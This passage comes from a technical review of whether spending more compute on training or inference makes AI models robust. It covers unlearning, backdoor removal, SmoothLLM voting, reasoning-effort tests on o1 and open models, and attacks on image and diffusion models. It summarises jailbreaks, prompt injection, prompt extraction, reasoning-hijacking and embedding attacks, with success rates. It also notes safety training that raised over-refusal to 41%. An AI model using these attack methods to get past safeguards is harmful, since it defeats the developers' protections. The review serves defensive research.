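These experiments probably overstate the compute that adversarial training needs, because GCG finds attacks slowly. Howe and colleagues point out that a faster search on internal values, such as the one Xhonneux and colleagues use in CAT, could change the balance in the defender's favour.

### Distillation after unlearning

Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to bring back an ability that the developer removed, and adversarial training against prompts doesn't address this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against such relearning, and the amount of compute the defence uses can be adjusted. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

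An initial experiment showed that changing a model's outputs isn't enough to remove a capability. A small model was trained on English and Korean text, then trained further until its outputs almost matched those of a model that had seen only English. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

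Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, damages a copy of the resulting model, and then repairs the copy by distilling the undamaged version into it. The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard, and β sets the size of the random part. At α = 0 the weights don't change, while at α = β = 1 the copy starts from scratch. A higher α made the ability harder to relearn but also meant that the repair took more training. β had much less effect, and simply shrinking the weights without adding any noise could also work.

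Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with retraining from scratch on data from which they had removed everything related to the unwanted ability. They measured robustness after a relearning attack as

(result for UNDO − result for unlearning alone) / (result for retraining − result for unlearning alone)

A score of 0 means UNDO is no better than unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means it is as good as retraining. The attack on each model used the most successful of several learning rates.

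In the language test, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute. In a second test, which removed a model's ability to multiply and divide but kept addition and subtraction, robustness rose steeply at first and then more slowly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires the developer to check all of it.

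The benefit from compute is much clearer here than with AdvUnlearn's extra attack steps, but this method also uses far more compute. The unlearning step took 100 training steps in the language test and 10 in the arithmetic test, while the repair can take most of a pretraining run. A developer who already plans to distil a model, for instance to make a smaller version that takes less compute to run, needs much less extra compute because only the unlearning step is new.

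The models in these tests had just 100 million and 300 million parameters. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model. UNDO made that knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. If so, the remaining damage came from spending too little compute after the unlearning.

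### Damage that looks like the price of security

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used defences against backdoors to test whether training-based defences must reduce a model's ability in order to make it secure. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever the input contains a secret trigger. The developer can try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. Papers usually report the resulting drop in accuracy as an effect of removing the backdoor.

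Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to twins of the poisoned models, trained in the same way but with no working backdoor. Any accuracy a twin loses therefore can't result from removing a backdoor. Across seven defences for image classifiers, accuracy fell by an average of 2.34 percentage points in the poisoned models and 1.98 in the twins. One defence, SAU, lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.70 points, almost twice the drop in the poisoned models.

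However, the difference between 2.34 and 1.98 isn't a good estimate of how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor. The poisoned models were already about 2 points less accurate than their twins before any defence, and further training may have recovered some of that loss. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim to know how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the removal itself. The results do show that these defences would reduce accuracy even if there were no backdoor to remove.

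Security and damage tended to rise together as training became more intense. Xu and colleagues measure intensity by adding up the learning rate over the whole defence. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The table shows 13 runs of 150 training steps each on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give the drop in MMLU score, in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Runs | ASR after the defence | Loss in poisoned model | Loss in twin |
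|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 3 | 14–64% | 3.2–7.9 | 3.2–4.6 |
| 0.00003 | 2 | 0–10% | 5.9–8.0 | 5.9–6.2 |
| 0.00004 | 4 | 0% | 5.4–10.1 | 5.7–8.3 |
| 0.00005 | 4 | 0% | 8.0–11.9 | 8.5–11.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.00004, the backdoor no longer worked in any run. Raising the rate to 0.00005 did not measurably improve security but generally did more damage, including to the twins.

All 13 runs had the same number of steps, so they should have used about the same compute. The image classifiers showed the same pattern. After ten passes through the same amount of clean data, the average ASR was 86% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61% at 0.02 and 2% at 0.05. The developer can therefore improve security substantially by raising the learning rate, without using more processor time. A researcher who attributes the improvement to "more training" could mistake the effect of the learning rate for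 an effect of compute.

The pattern isn't exact. In two other Qwen runs, with a learning rate of 0.0002, increasing the number of steps from 200 to 600 lowered the ASR only from 96% to 94%, while the twin's loss rose from 3.1 to 4.6 points. These runs probably trained small added modules instead of all the weights, so their learning rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Mistral 7B lost 33.7 points on MMLU after 40 steps of a defence and 32.1 after 120. Xu and colleagues describe their work on language models as exploratory and don't base their main claims on it.

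More compute can also remove a backdoor without lasting damage if the developer has enough clean data. In a test on image classifiers, Xu and colleagues varied the amount of data from 1% to 100% of the original amount of training data and made ten passes through it each time, so the largest run had about 100 times as many steps as the smallest. The defence removed the backdoor from none of the ten models with 1% of the data and from all ten with 100%. The twins' average loss was 0.3 points with 1% of the data, 1.1 points with 10%, and indistinguishable from zero with 100%. Data and compute rose together, so this test can't separate their effects.

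A poorly trained starting model can hide the damage a defence does to accuracy. In BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of backdoor tests, the models for three attacks kept a high learning rate throughout training instead of lowering it towards the end. On twins trained this way for WaNet, one of those attacks, three common defences raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues lowered the learning rate in the normal way, the same defences reduced accuracy by 0.78 points. The defences had appeared to improve accuracy because they completed the original training.

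### How far the returns diminish

Returns to training compute usually diminish. For the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained, the first few rounds brought most of the fall in ASR, and later increases in training compute raised the compute an attacker needed less than proportionally. Backdoor removal on Qwen reached an ASR of zero, so the test could not measure any further benefit, though with only 100 triggered prompts per model the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The main exception is UNDO's language test, where robustness kept rising roughly in line with compute until it approached that of retraining.

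In several of these experiments, much of the compute goes towards keeping the model useful. Plain ESD on the text encoder and UNDO's noise both suppress an ability with little compute, but they also damage the model's other abilities. AdvUnlearn's retain term limits that damage during training, while UNDO repairs it after adding the noise.

Experiments that vary only the compute keep the other settings fixed, though the best settings may depend on the compute available. For example, Zhang and colleagues searched for a good weight for the retain term, but report only one result for the one-step version. Tuning each version separately would make the comparison fairer, but the compute used for tuning should then be included in the total.

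A curve for one method also cannot show that another method would need far less compute. AdvUnlearn takes hours to train even with a single attack step, so no one could infer from its results that TEA could match it on static prompts after 5 seconds.

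## Experiments that vary the compute spent at inference

Compute is easier to vary with an inference-time defence than with adversarial training, because the developer can change how much the same model uses per request without another training run. To use more, the developer can, for example, run the model several times on each request or, if the model reasons in writing before it answers, let it reason for longer.

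### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM, one of the earliest defences against jailbreaks, takes the first approach. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing even 5% of the characters in a string that GCG adds to a harmful request usually cut the string's success rate by at least half.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each copy, and runs the model on each. A judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers; otherwise, it returns a harmless one.

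If each altered copy independently has a probability α of failing to jailbreak the model, then

chance of a harmless answer = sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. When α is 80%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time with one copy, 4% with two and 0.6% with ten. Two copies already help a lot because a tie counts as harmless. But voting makes the more common outcome more certain, even if that outcome is harmful. When α is 30%, the attack succeeds 70% of the time with one copy, 49% with two and 85% with ten.

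The vote worked well against GCG. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 52% on Llama 2. Using two copies, each with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and using more than six brought both below 1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first extra run.

Running ten copies of a prompt takes ten times the compute, although a developer with enough processors can run them at the same time and avoid most of the delay. The random changes also make ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. A variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack matched the undefended model on a test of following instructions.

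Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one string and SmoothLLM usually needs no more than 20 to defend against it. However, the defender has to run the extra copies for harmless requests too. With ten copies per request, the extra queries exceed 256,000 after about 28,000 requests, and an attacker can reuse the same string.

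SmoothLLM is weaker against attacks in ordinary English, because a few wrong letters leave their meaning intact. It only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this protection as moderate and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead. In the later comparison of guards on Llama 3, SmoothLLM gave no overall protection. Robey and colleagues found that a version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM was no stronger than the original, but that is little evidence about attacks that don't depend on exact characters.

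### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and the developer can ask for more or fewer of them. Longer reasoning adds delay as well as compute because the model must generate the steps one after another, whereas SmoothLLM's copies can be processed in parallel.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks fail. The researchers ran o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, at several requested levels of reasoning effort. They measured the compute the models used and varied the attacker's effort separately. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and, except in the image tests, added no defensive prompts.

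Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In the mathematical tasks, the prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. In a browsing task, the attacker tried to make the model output "COMPROMISED" by placing instructions in a web page.

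| Attack | What the attacker varied | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Length of the examples | On mathematical tasks, success fell towards zero |
| A language model that learns from its failed attempts | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Success fell on mathematical tasks but hardly changed on misuse requests |
| Optimised embeddings, using access to the weights | Number of embeddings and optimisation steps | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough embeddings still worked |
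| Instructions in a web page | Number of insertions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Altered images | Nothing | Accuracy improved, but many attacks still succeeded |

Attack success didn't always fall steadily as the model did more reasoning. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little compute to follow the attacker's instructions.

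Extra reasoning helped less against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, but it was about 16 at all three levels in between. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the levels other than the one where it was found. At the lowest level, 36% of these prompts worked, compared with 21%, 20% and 19% at the top three, so the last two increases in reasoning hardly affected existing attacks.

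### Requests that break no clear rule

More reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether a request was forbidden. In one example, o1 refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but when asked how people had done this in the past, it described common methods and discussed prevention. The grading program counted this as a failure, but Zaremba and colleagues point out that nothing in the answer was illegal.

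The attacking language model found rewrites of this kind within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, not a failure of robustness. That is a fair defence of the model, since it can't enforce a rule that its policy doesn't contain. But information with both harmful and harmless uses can help an attacker even if the policy allows it, so someone has to decide what the policy should forbid before reasoning can help the model apply it.

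Longer reasoning helped against familiar ways of disguising a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored each model on the worst 10% of its answers to each request. The scores improved almost steadily as the models used more compute.

An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. One prompt, called "think less", reduced the reasoning of o1-mini and made it easier to attack, while o1-preview was more resistant. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning. However, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". Difficult prompts could also cause both the long reasoning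 and the failures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning helped the attacks succeed.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to control how long each model reasoned. If a model's reasoning ended early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they made it give a final answer. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

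The experiments covered prompt injection, plain harmful requests and prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to get a secret key out of the model's instructions. As the token limit increased from 100 to 16,000, the share of attacks that QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 35% to about 75% for prompt injection and from about 60% to about 80% for extraction. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps little when the rule is ambiguous.

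The prompts included an explicit instruction to ignore any instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this. The gain was also modest for the compute used. If the prompt-injection rates applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would need 3 attempts for a 95% chance of success against QwQ-32B at the lowest limit and 11 at the highest. The defender would use 160 times as many reasoning tokens per request to add those eight attempts.

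These results count only the final answer. If the attacker can also read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something. Suppose each token has a probability p of revealing a secret or forbidden content, given that nothing has leaked before. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the probability of at least one leak in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of introducing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. The real risk surely varies between prompts and between tokens, but extending a piece of reasoning still can't lower the chance that it contains a leak, because the longer version includes everything in the shorter one.

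When Wu and colleagues checked the models' reasoning instead of their final answers, they found that more compute made the models much less secure, which they call an inverse scaling law. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of malicious content in about 90% of prompt-injection tests at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

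How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is no longer secret once it appears in visible reasoning, and instructions for causing harm are useful to an attacker even if the final answer is a refusal. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to do something, so the attack fails if the model considers the malicious instruction in its reasoning but ignores it in its final answer.

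Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can call tools while they reason, so a malicious instruction can take effect before the final answer. In a test with simulated tool calls, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Users of an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning.

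### Adversarial training and inference compute together

Images were a weak point in OpenAI's tests. Altered pictures from a set called Attack-Bard fooled the version of o1 that accepts images 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) quote these figures in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* and offer an explanation. If an attack alters the model's perception so much that it describes a bird as a person swimming, further reasoning starts from the wrong description.

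Under the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), inference compute helps more when the components of the attacked data resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training should therefore make later inference compute more effective, because it teaches the model to interpret altered inputs well enough to follow instructions about them.

To test this, they compared three related models that accept images and text. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA had a vision encoder, the part that processes images, fine-tuned on slightly altered images. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training both when its vision encoder first learned from images and when the full model learned to follow instructions. On a set of attacked images and questions, their average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

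In one experiment by McDonald and colleagues, a model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in a picture. The attacker could read the model's weights and adjusted the pixels in small steps to force a wrong answer. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the picture, and the researchers increased the compute by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed across 12 combinations of image and question. The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

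| Model | Limit on changes | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 16 | no success in 100 | no success in 100 | no success in 100 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

With the larger limit, including the description five times made the attack on Delta2-LLaVA take 2.5 times as many steps, compared with 1.4 times for FARE-LLaVA and 1.2 times for LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA benefited more when the changes were smaller and therefore closer to what it had seen in training. Both results fit the hypothesis. However, the description contained the correct answer, so the experiment tested whether a model can rely on text when its view of the picture is corrupted, which is a narrower ability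 than reasoning about an attack. For Delta2-LLaVA, two-thirds of the added steps came from including the description once, and repeating it added the other third.

Another test used a visual prompt injection and measured how unlikely the model was to produce the attacker's target text, so higher scores are safer. After 300 attack steps, Delta2-LLaVA scored 21.1 with a warning not to be influenced by text in the image, and 12.4 without it. The warning barely changed the score for FARE-LLaVA, from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack on LLaVA succeeded despite it. McDonald and colleagues had started each answer with a suitable description of the image, and the warning had little effect without that description.

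The test on Attack-Bard is closer to ordinary use. The attacker had no access to the tested models, and the models used the extra compute to describe the picture before choosing a label. The table shows the share of the 200 pictures each model classified correctly.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
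| LLaVA-v1.5 | no | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | yes | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | yes | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | no | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | no | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models had to choose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so accuracy isn't directly comparable between the two groups, and the more useful measure is how much reasoning improved each model's accuracy. The adversarially trained models gained about as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones, while the other three gained 4.5 to 6 points less on attacked pictures.

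McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit on attacked pictures only for the two adversarially trained models, partly because they use a strict significance threshold of 1%. LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points would pass the more common 5% threshold, and it differs from FARE-LLaVA's 9.5 points by only six pictures. The advantage of adversarial training over reasoning is much clearer. Delta2-LLaVA was right about 62% of the attacked pictures without reasoning, compared with 44.5% for LLaVA with reasoning.

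In the most direct test, McDonald and colleagues compared one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, before and after adversarial training. The original model gained little from thousands of reasoning tokens per attacked picture. After they fine-tuned its vision encoder on altered images, longer reasoning brought a significant gain. The fine-tuning was fairly light, as a full run took 9,000 steps of 24 images each on four Nvidia H100s. The researchers averaged 30 evaluations because a set of 200 pictures gives noisy results.

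These experiments are the best evidence that compute spent on training and compute spent at inference can complement each other, but they can also replace each other. Some versions of InternVL that training had made more robust gained less from longer reasoning, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Those versions were also less accurate on clean images.

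A developer who uses more compute once on training might need less reasoning per request for the same security, which could save a lot of compute in a service with many users. McDonald and colleagues didn't calculate this tradeoff in compute, and they tested it only for attacks on images. It is still unknown whether adversarial training against text jailbreaks would similarly increase the security gained from reasoning.

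### Results from newer reasoning models

Later work has confirmed that longer reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful aim. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, placed them in long texts and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine the fragments. They counted an answer as safe unless a judge gave it the highest score for harm.

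Without any surrounding text, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave safe answers 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, the shares were 12%, 40% and 63%. Raising the effort from medium to high therefore still helped on the harder version with surrounding text, though it made little difference on the easier one.

The improvement in the smaller gpt-oss-20b required much longer reasoning. With 16,000 tokens of context, its average reasoning grew from 311 characters at low effort to 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high, while the share of safe answers rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%. The second increase in length was slightly larger than the first but raised the share of safe answers by less than a third as much. The share of cases in which the model didn't recognise the harmful aim fell from 73% to 13%, which probably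 explains much of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues also tested safety training on another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One method, SafePATH, raised the share of safe answers from 34% to 82%, but over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2%. They didn't report over-refusal at different reasoning levels, so a developer can't tell whether longer reasoning would reduce it.

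Extra reasoning did not make the same family of models more secure against attacks that exploit the reasoning process. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports success rates above 85% for two such attacks on gpt-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The benefit of extra reasoning therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

The most recent evidence, on GPT-5.6 Terra, shows a small benefit from more inference compute. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), the success rate of prompt injections in one set of agent tasks fell from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6% at high effort when the attacker had one attempt, and from 48.4% to 43.6% when it had ten. The attacker had trained only against medium effort, so an attacker who adapted to each setting might narrow or remove the difference.

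Such a gain could take a lot of compute. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), raising the effort setting from low to high on tic-tac-toe multiplied the output tokens by about five for GPT-5 mini and seven for GPT-5 nano. The ratio may be different for GPT-5.6 Terra on agent tasks, but even doubling the tokens would be a large increase for a reduction of less than 2 percentage points.

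Commercial services also make it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. An attack described in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) succeeded against GPT-5 in 14% of cases at minimal reasoning effort, 23% at low effort and none at medium effort. The service rejected most of the medium-effort requests with an error message, so a separate filter probably caused the drop to zero.

Some experiments found that longer reasoning can weaken refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning weakened the internal signals associated with refusal and made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), models often recognised a harmful request at first, then overrode that judgement in later reasoning. The paper proposes further training to correct the steps where this happens, so here too a developer may need to improve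 training before extra inference compute becomes useful.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of the nine reasoning models they tested withstood repeated pressure over a conversation better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but that misleading suggestions worked against all nine. A defence based on the model's confidence had helped ordinary models but failed on the reasoning models because long reasoning made them overconfident.

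Developers can save compute by replacing written reasoning with a few internal vectors, but this may lose some of the protection. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models using these vectors were generally more vulnerable than models that wrote out their steps. Results from a large public contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), add to the evidence that size alone isn't a reliable defence. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but the difference in their robustness was not proportionate, and models' general ability had little consistent link to their security.

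### Attacks that run up the bill

If a model controls the length of its own reasoning, an attacker can make it use far more compute than usual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks, which aim to make a system slow or expensive to run rather than to produce forbidden output. It cites a report that a single innocuous-looking prompt led to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

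Denial-of-service attacks usually rely on many requests. In this attack, each request can be short and look harmless, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it. The answer can also be correct, in which case a filter that checks only the output would find nothing wrong. Other users may have to wait longer because they share the same processors.

Suppose an ordinary request takes 1,000 reasoning tokens and an attacker's request takes 30,000. If attackers send 1% of all requests, the service uses 29% more reasoning tokens than it would if every request were ordinary. A defence that runs the model several times per request can multiply the tokens an attack uses. If SmoothLLM's altered copies of the prompt still caused the long reasoning, ten copies would take about 300,000 tokens for one malicious request.

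The main defence that Gu and colleagues discuss is a work budget, which limits the computation a request can use. The limit has to apply to the stage that uses the most computation. For example, a limit on the length of the visible answer wouldn't stop a model from using 30,000 hidden reasoning tokens first. In the same example, a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the extra load from 29% to 3%.

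A strict limit on reasoning can also make the model less secure. QwQ-32B became more resistant to prompt injection as its reasoning limit rose to 16,000 tokens, and gpt-oss needed more reasoning to recognise harmful requests in long texts. A fixed budget gives attackers a reason to fill it with irrelevant work. In some cases, Zaremba and colleagues' attacking model discovered such distraction attacks. Developers therefore have to set the limit high enough for difficult but legitimate requests, even though attackers can use all of it.

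## Tests with stronger attackers and with open weights

Many of the attack success rates so far come from prompts collected before the defence was tested. Researchers have used UnlearnDiffAtk both as a fixed set of prompts and as an attack that adapts to each model, and the reported success rates differ widely. Zheng and colleagues report rates of 3.5% against AdvUnlearn and 15.5% against RECE with a fixed set. Yin and colleagues report 21.1% and 65.5% when the attack adapted to each model. Differences in detectors and settings may explain part of the gap, but even the undefended model produced nudity for only 57.8% of the fixed prompts, compared with 100% of the adapted ones.

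### Attacks that use an embedding instead of words

The CCE attack, which feeds the model a learned embedding in place of ordinary words, changes the ranking of defences more than any text attack does. Yin and colleagues tested it on four methods that train Stable Diffusion v1.4 against attacks. S-GRACE is their own method, and R.A.C.E. is an earlier one that trains the denoising network. All success rates in the table are for nudity.

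| Method | Training time | Ordinary prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | 4 min | 2.1% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 59.9% | 15.0 |
| STEREO | 40 min | 3.5% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 5.6% | 15.7 |
| R.A.C.E. | 72 min | 5.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 71.1% | 16.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1,170 min | 7.8% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 57.8% | 15.0 |

AdvUnlearn took about 29 times as long to train as STEREO, but CCE, which attacks with a learned embedding, succeeded ten times as often against AdvUnlearn as against STEREO. If each picture were an independent attempt, a CCE attacker would need to generate 4 pictures for a 95% chance of success against AdvUnlearn and 52 against STEREO. However, STEREO did worse than both AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE against the two text attacks.

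STEREO works in two stages. The first takes 33 minutes and uses CCE to search for embeddings that bring the erased concept back. The second takes 7 minutes and trains the model to erase the concept, including the forms the search found. Most of STEREO's compute therefore goes to the kind of attack used in the test. AdvUnlearn's search takes far longer, 950 minutes, but doesn't prepare the model for CCE.

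Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to how many random samples each search uses. A search checks whether an embedding brings back the concept by comparing the model's noise predictions with the true noise, ideally over many random samples of noise and many denoising steps. That would take too long, so AdvUnlearn draws one new sample at each search step, and R.A.C.E. and S-GRACE reuse a single sample throughout. The embeddings they find therefore represent the concept less accurately. CCE uses many more samples, and Yin and colleagues think it finds embeddings that these defences never trained against.

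S-GRACE makes up for some of the lost accuracy by adding a term to the search:

search loss = ‖true noise − predicted noise‖² + λ × (1 − similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept)

The original text encoder measures the similarity, which takes little compute, but this term has a large effect on the attack success rate. With the same number of search steps each time, the rate under UnlearnDiffAtk was 73.9% with λ = 0, 12.7% with λ = 0.1 and 37.3% with λ = 0.5. Doubling the number of embeddings per round from 8 to 16, which takes more compute, lowered the rate only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a difference of one prompt out of 142, and FID rose from 15.0 to 16.0.

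S-GRACE also saves time in the erasure stage because it trains the text encoder to move the embeddings it has found away from the forbidden concept without running the denoising network. It uses a total of 32 embeddings over four rounds of search and erasure, compared with 800 for AdvUnlearn and 1,000 for R.A.C.E.

The rank correlation between training time and average attack success on nudity is about −0.2 across all eight defences that Yin and colleagues timed. The average covers ordinary prompts and the P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks. Like the earlier correlations, this one could easily be due to chance.

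S-GRACE's lead over other methods is also smaller for illegal activities than for nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 73.5% of tests on illegal activities against S-GRACE, compared with 80% against R.A.C.E. Yin and colleagues found that the search never produced embeddings that represented this category well, so the erasure stage had little useful input.

The CCE result is more credible than most comparisons by a method's own developers, because their method, S-GRACE, does badly in it. The exact rates depend on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn, measured a 39% success rate for CCE against it rather than 57.8%, but both figures are far above STEREO's 5.6%. *SuMa* also reports that CCE defeats AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E., and that STEREO resists it but reduces image quality. The SuMa method maps the erased concept onto a similar but distinct one, for instance turning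 a garbage truck into a semi-trailer truck. Its developers report an attack success rate comparable to STEREO's and a better balance between erasure and image quality.

An attacker can use CCE only if the system accepts an embedding as input. Ordinary hosted image services take text, so on these figures their developers would do better with S-GRACE than with STEREO. Anyone running an open-weight model can supply an embedding, so STEREO is the best choice of the four for these models, at least against attackers who don't change the weights.

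### White-box attacks on ten erased celebrities

Farashah and colleagues ran two white-box prompt attacks on models from which they had erased ten celebrities. The training times below are their general figures for each method, so erasing ten people may take longer.

| Method | Training time | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.7 h | 92% | 16.0% |
| UCE | 2 s | 76% | 8.4% |
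| GLoCE | 120 s | 38% | 14.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15 h | 6% | 0.0% |
| DES | 90 s | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | 5 s | 4% | 0.8% |

The three methods that retrain the text encoder resisted both attacks, and the three that change the denoising network did not. Training time again does not explain the difference. The UnlearnDiffAtk test used only 50 pictures, so TEA beat AdvUnlearn by a single picture, and TEA's true rate could be as high as 14%. But the gap between 6% and 38% is too large to be due to chance.

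GLoCE's results show that a test with ordinary prompts can overstate security. With ten celebrities erased, a recognition program identified them in only 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures from ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk could still recover erased faces in 38% of cases. GLoCE's gated modules protect other people's faces, which it preserved better than TEA did. GLoCE also takes extra time to generate every picture, and here that time improved the pictures of other people but not security.

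The recognition test can also overstate how well a defence works, because it counts a picture without a face as a success. The program detected a face in only 66% to 74% of ESD's pictures of erased celebrities, depending on how many people ESD had erased. For TEA, the share was always at least 96.8%.

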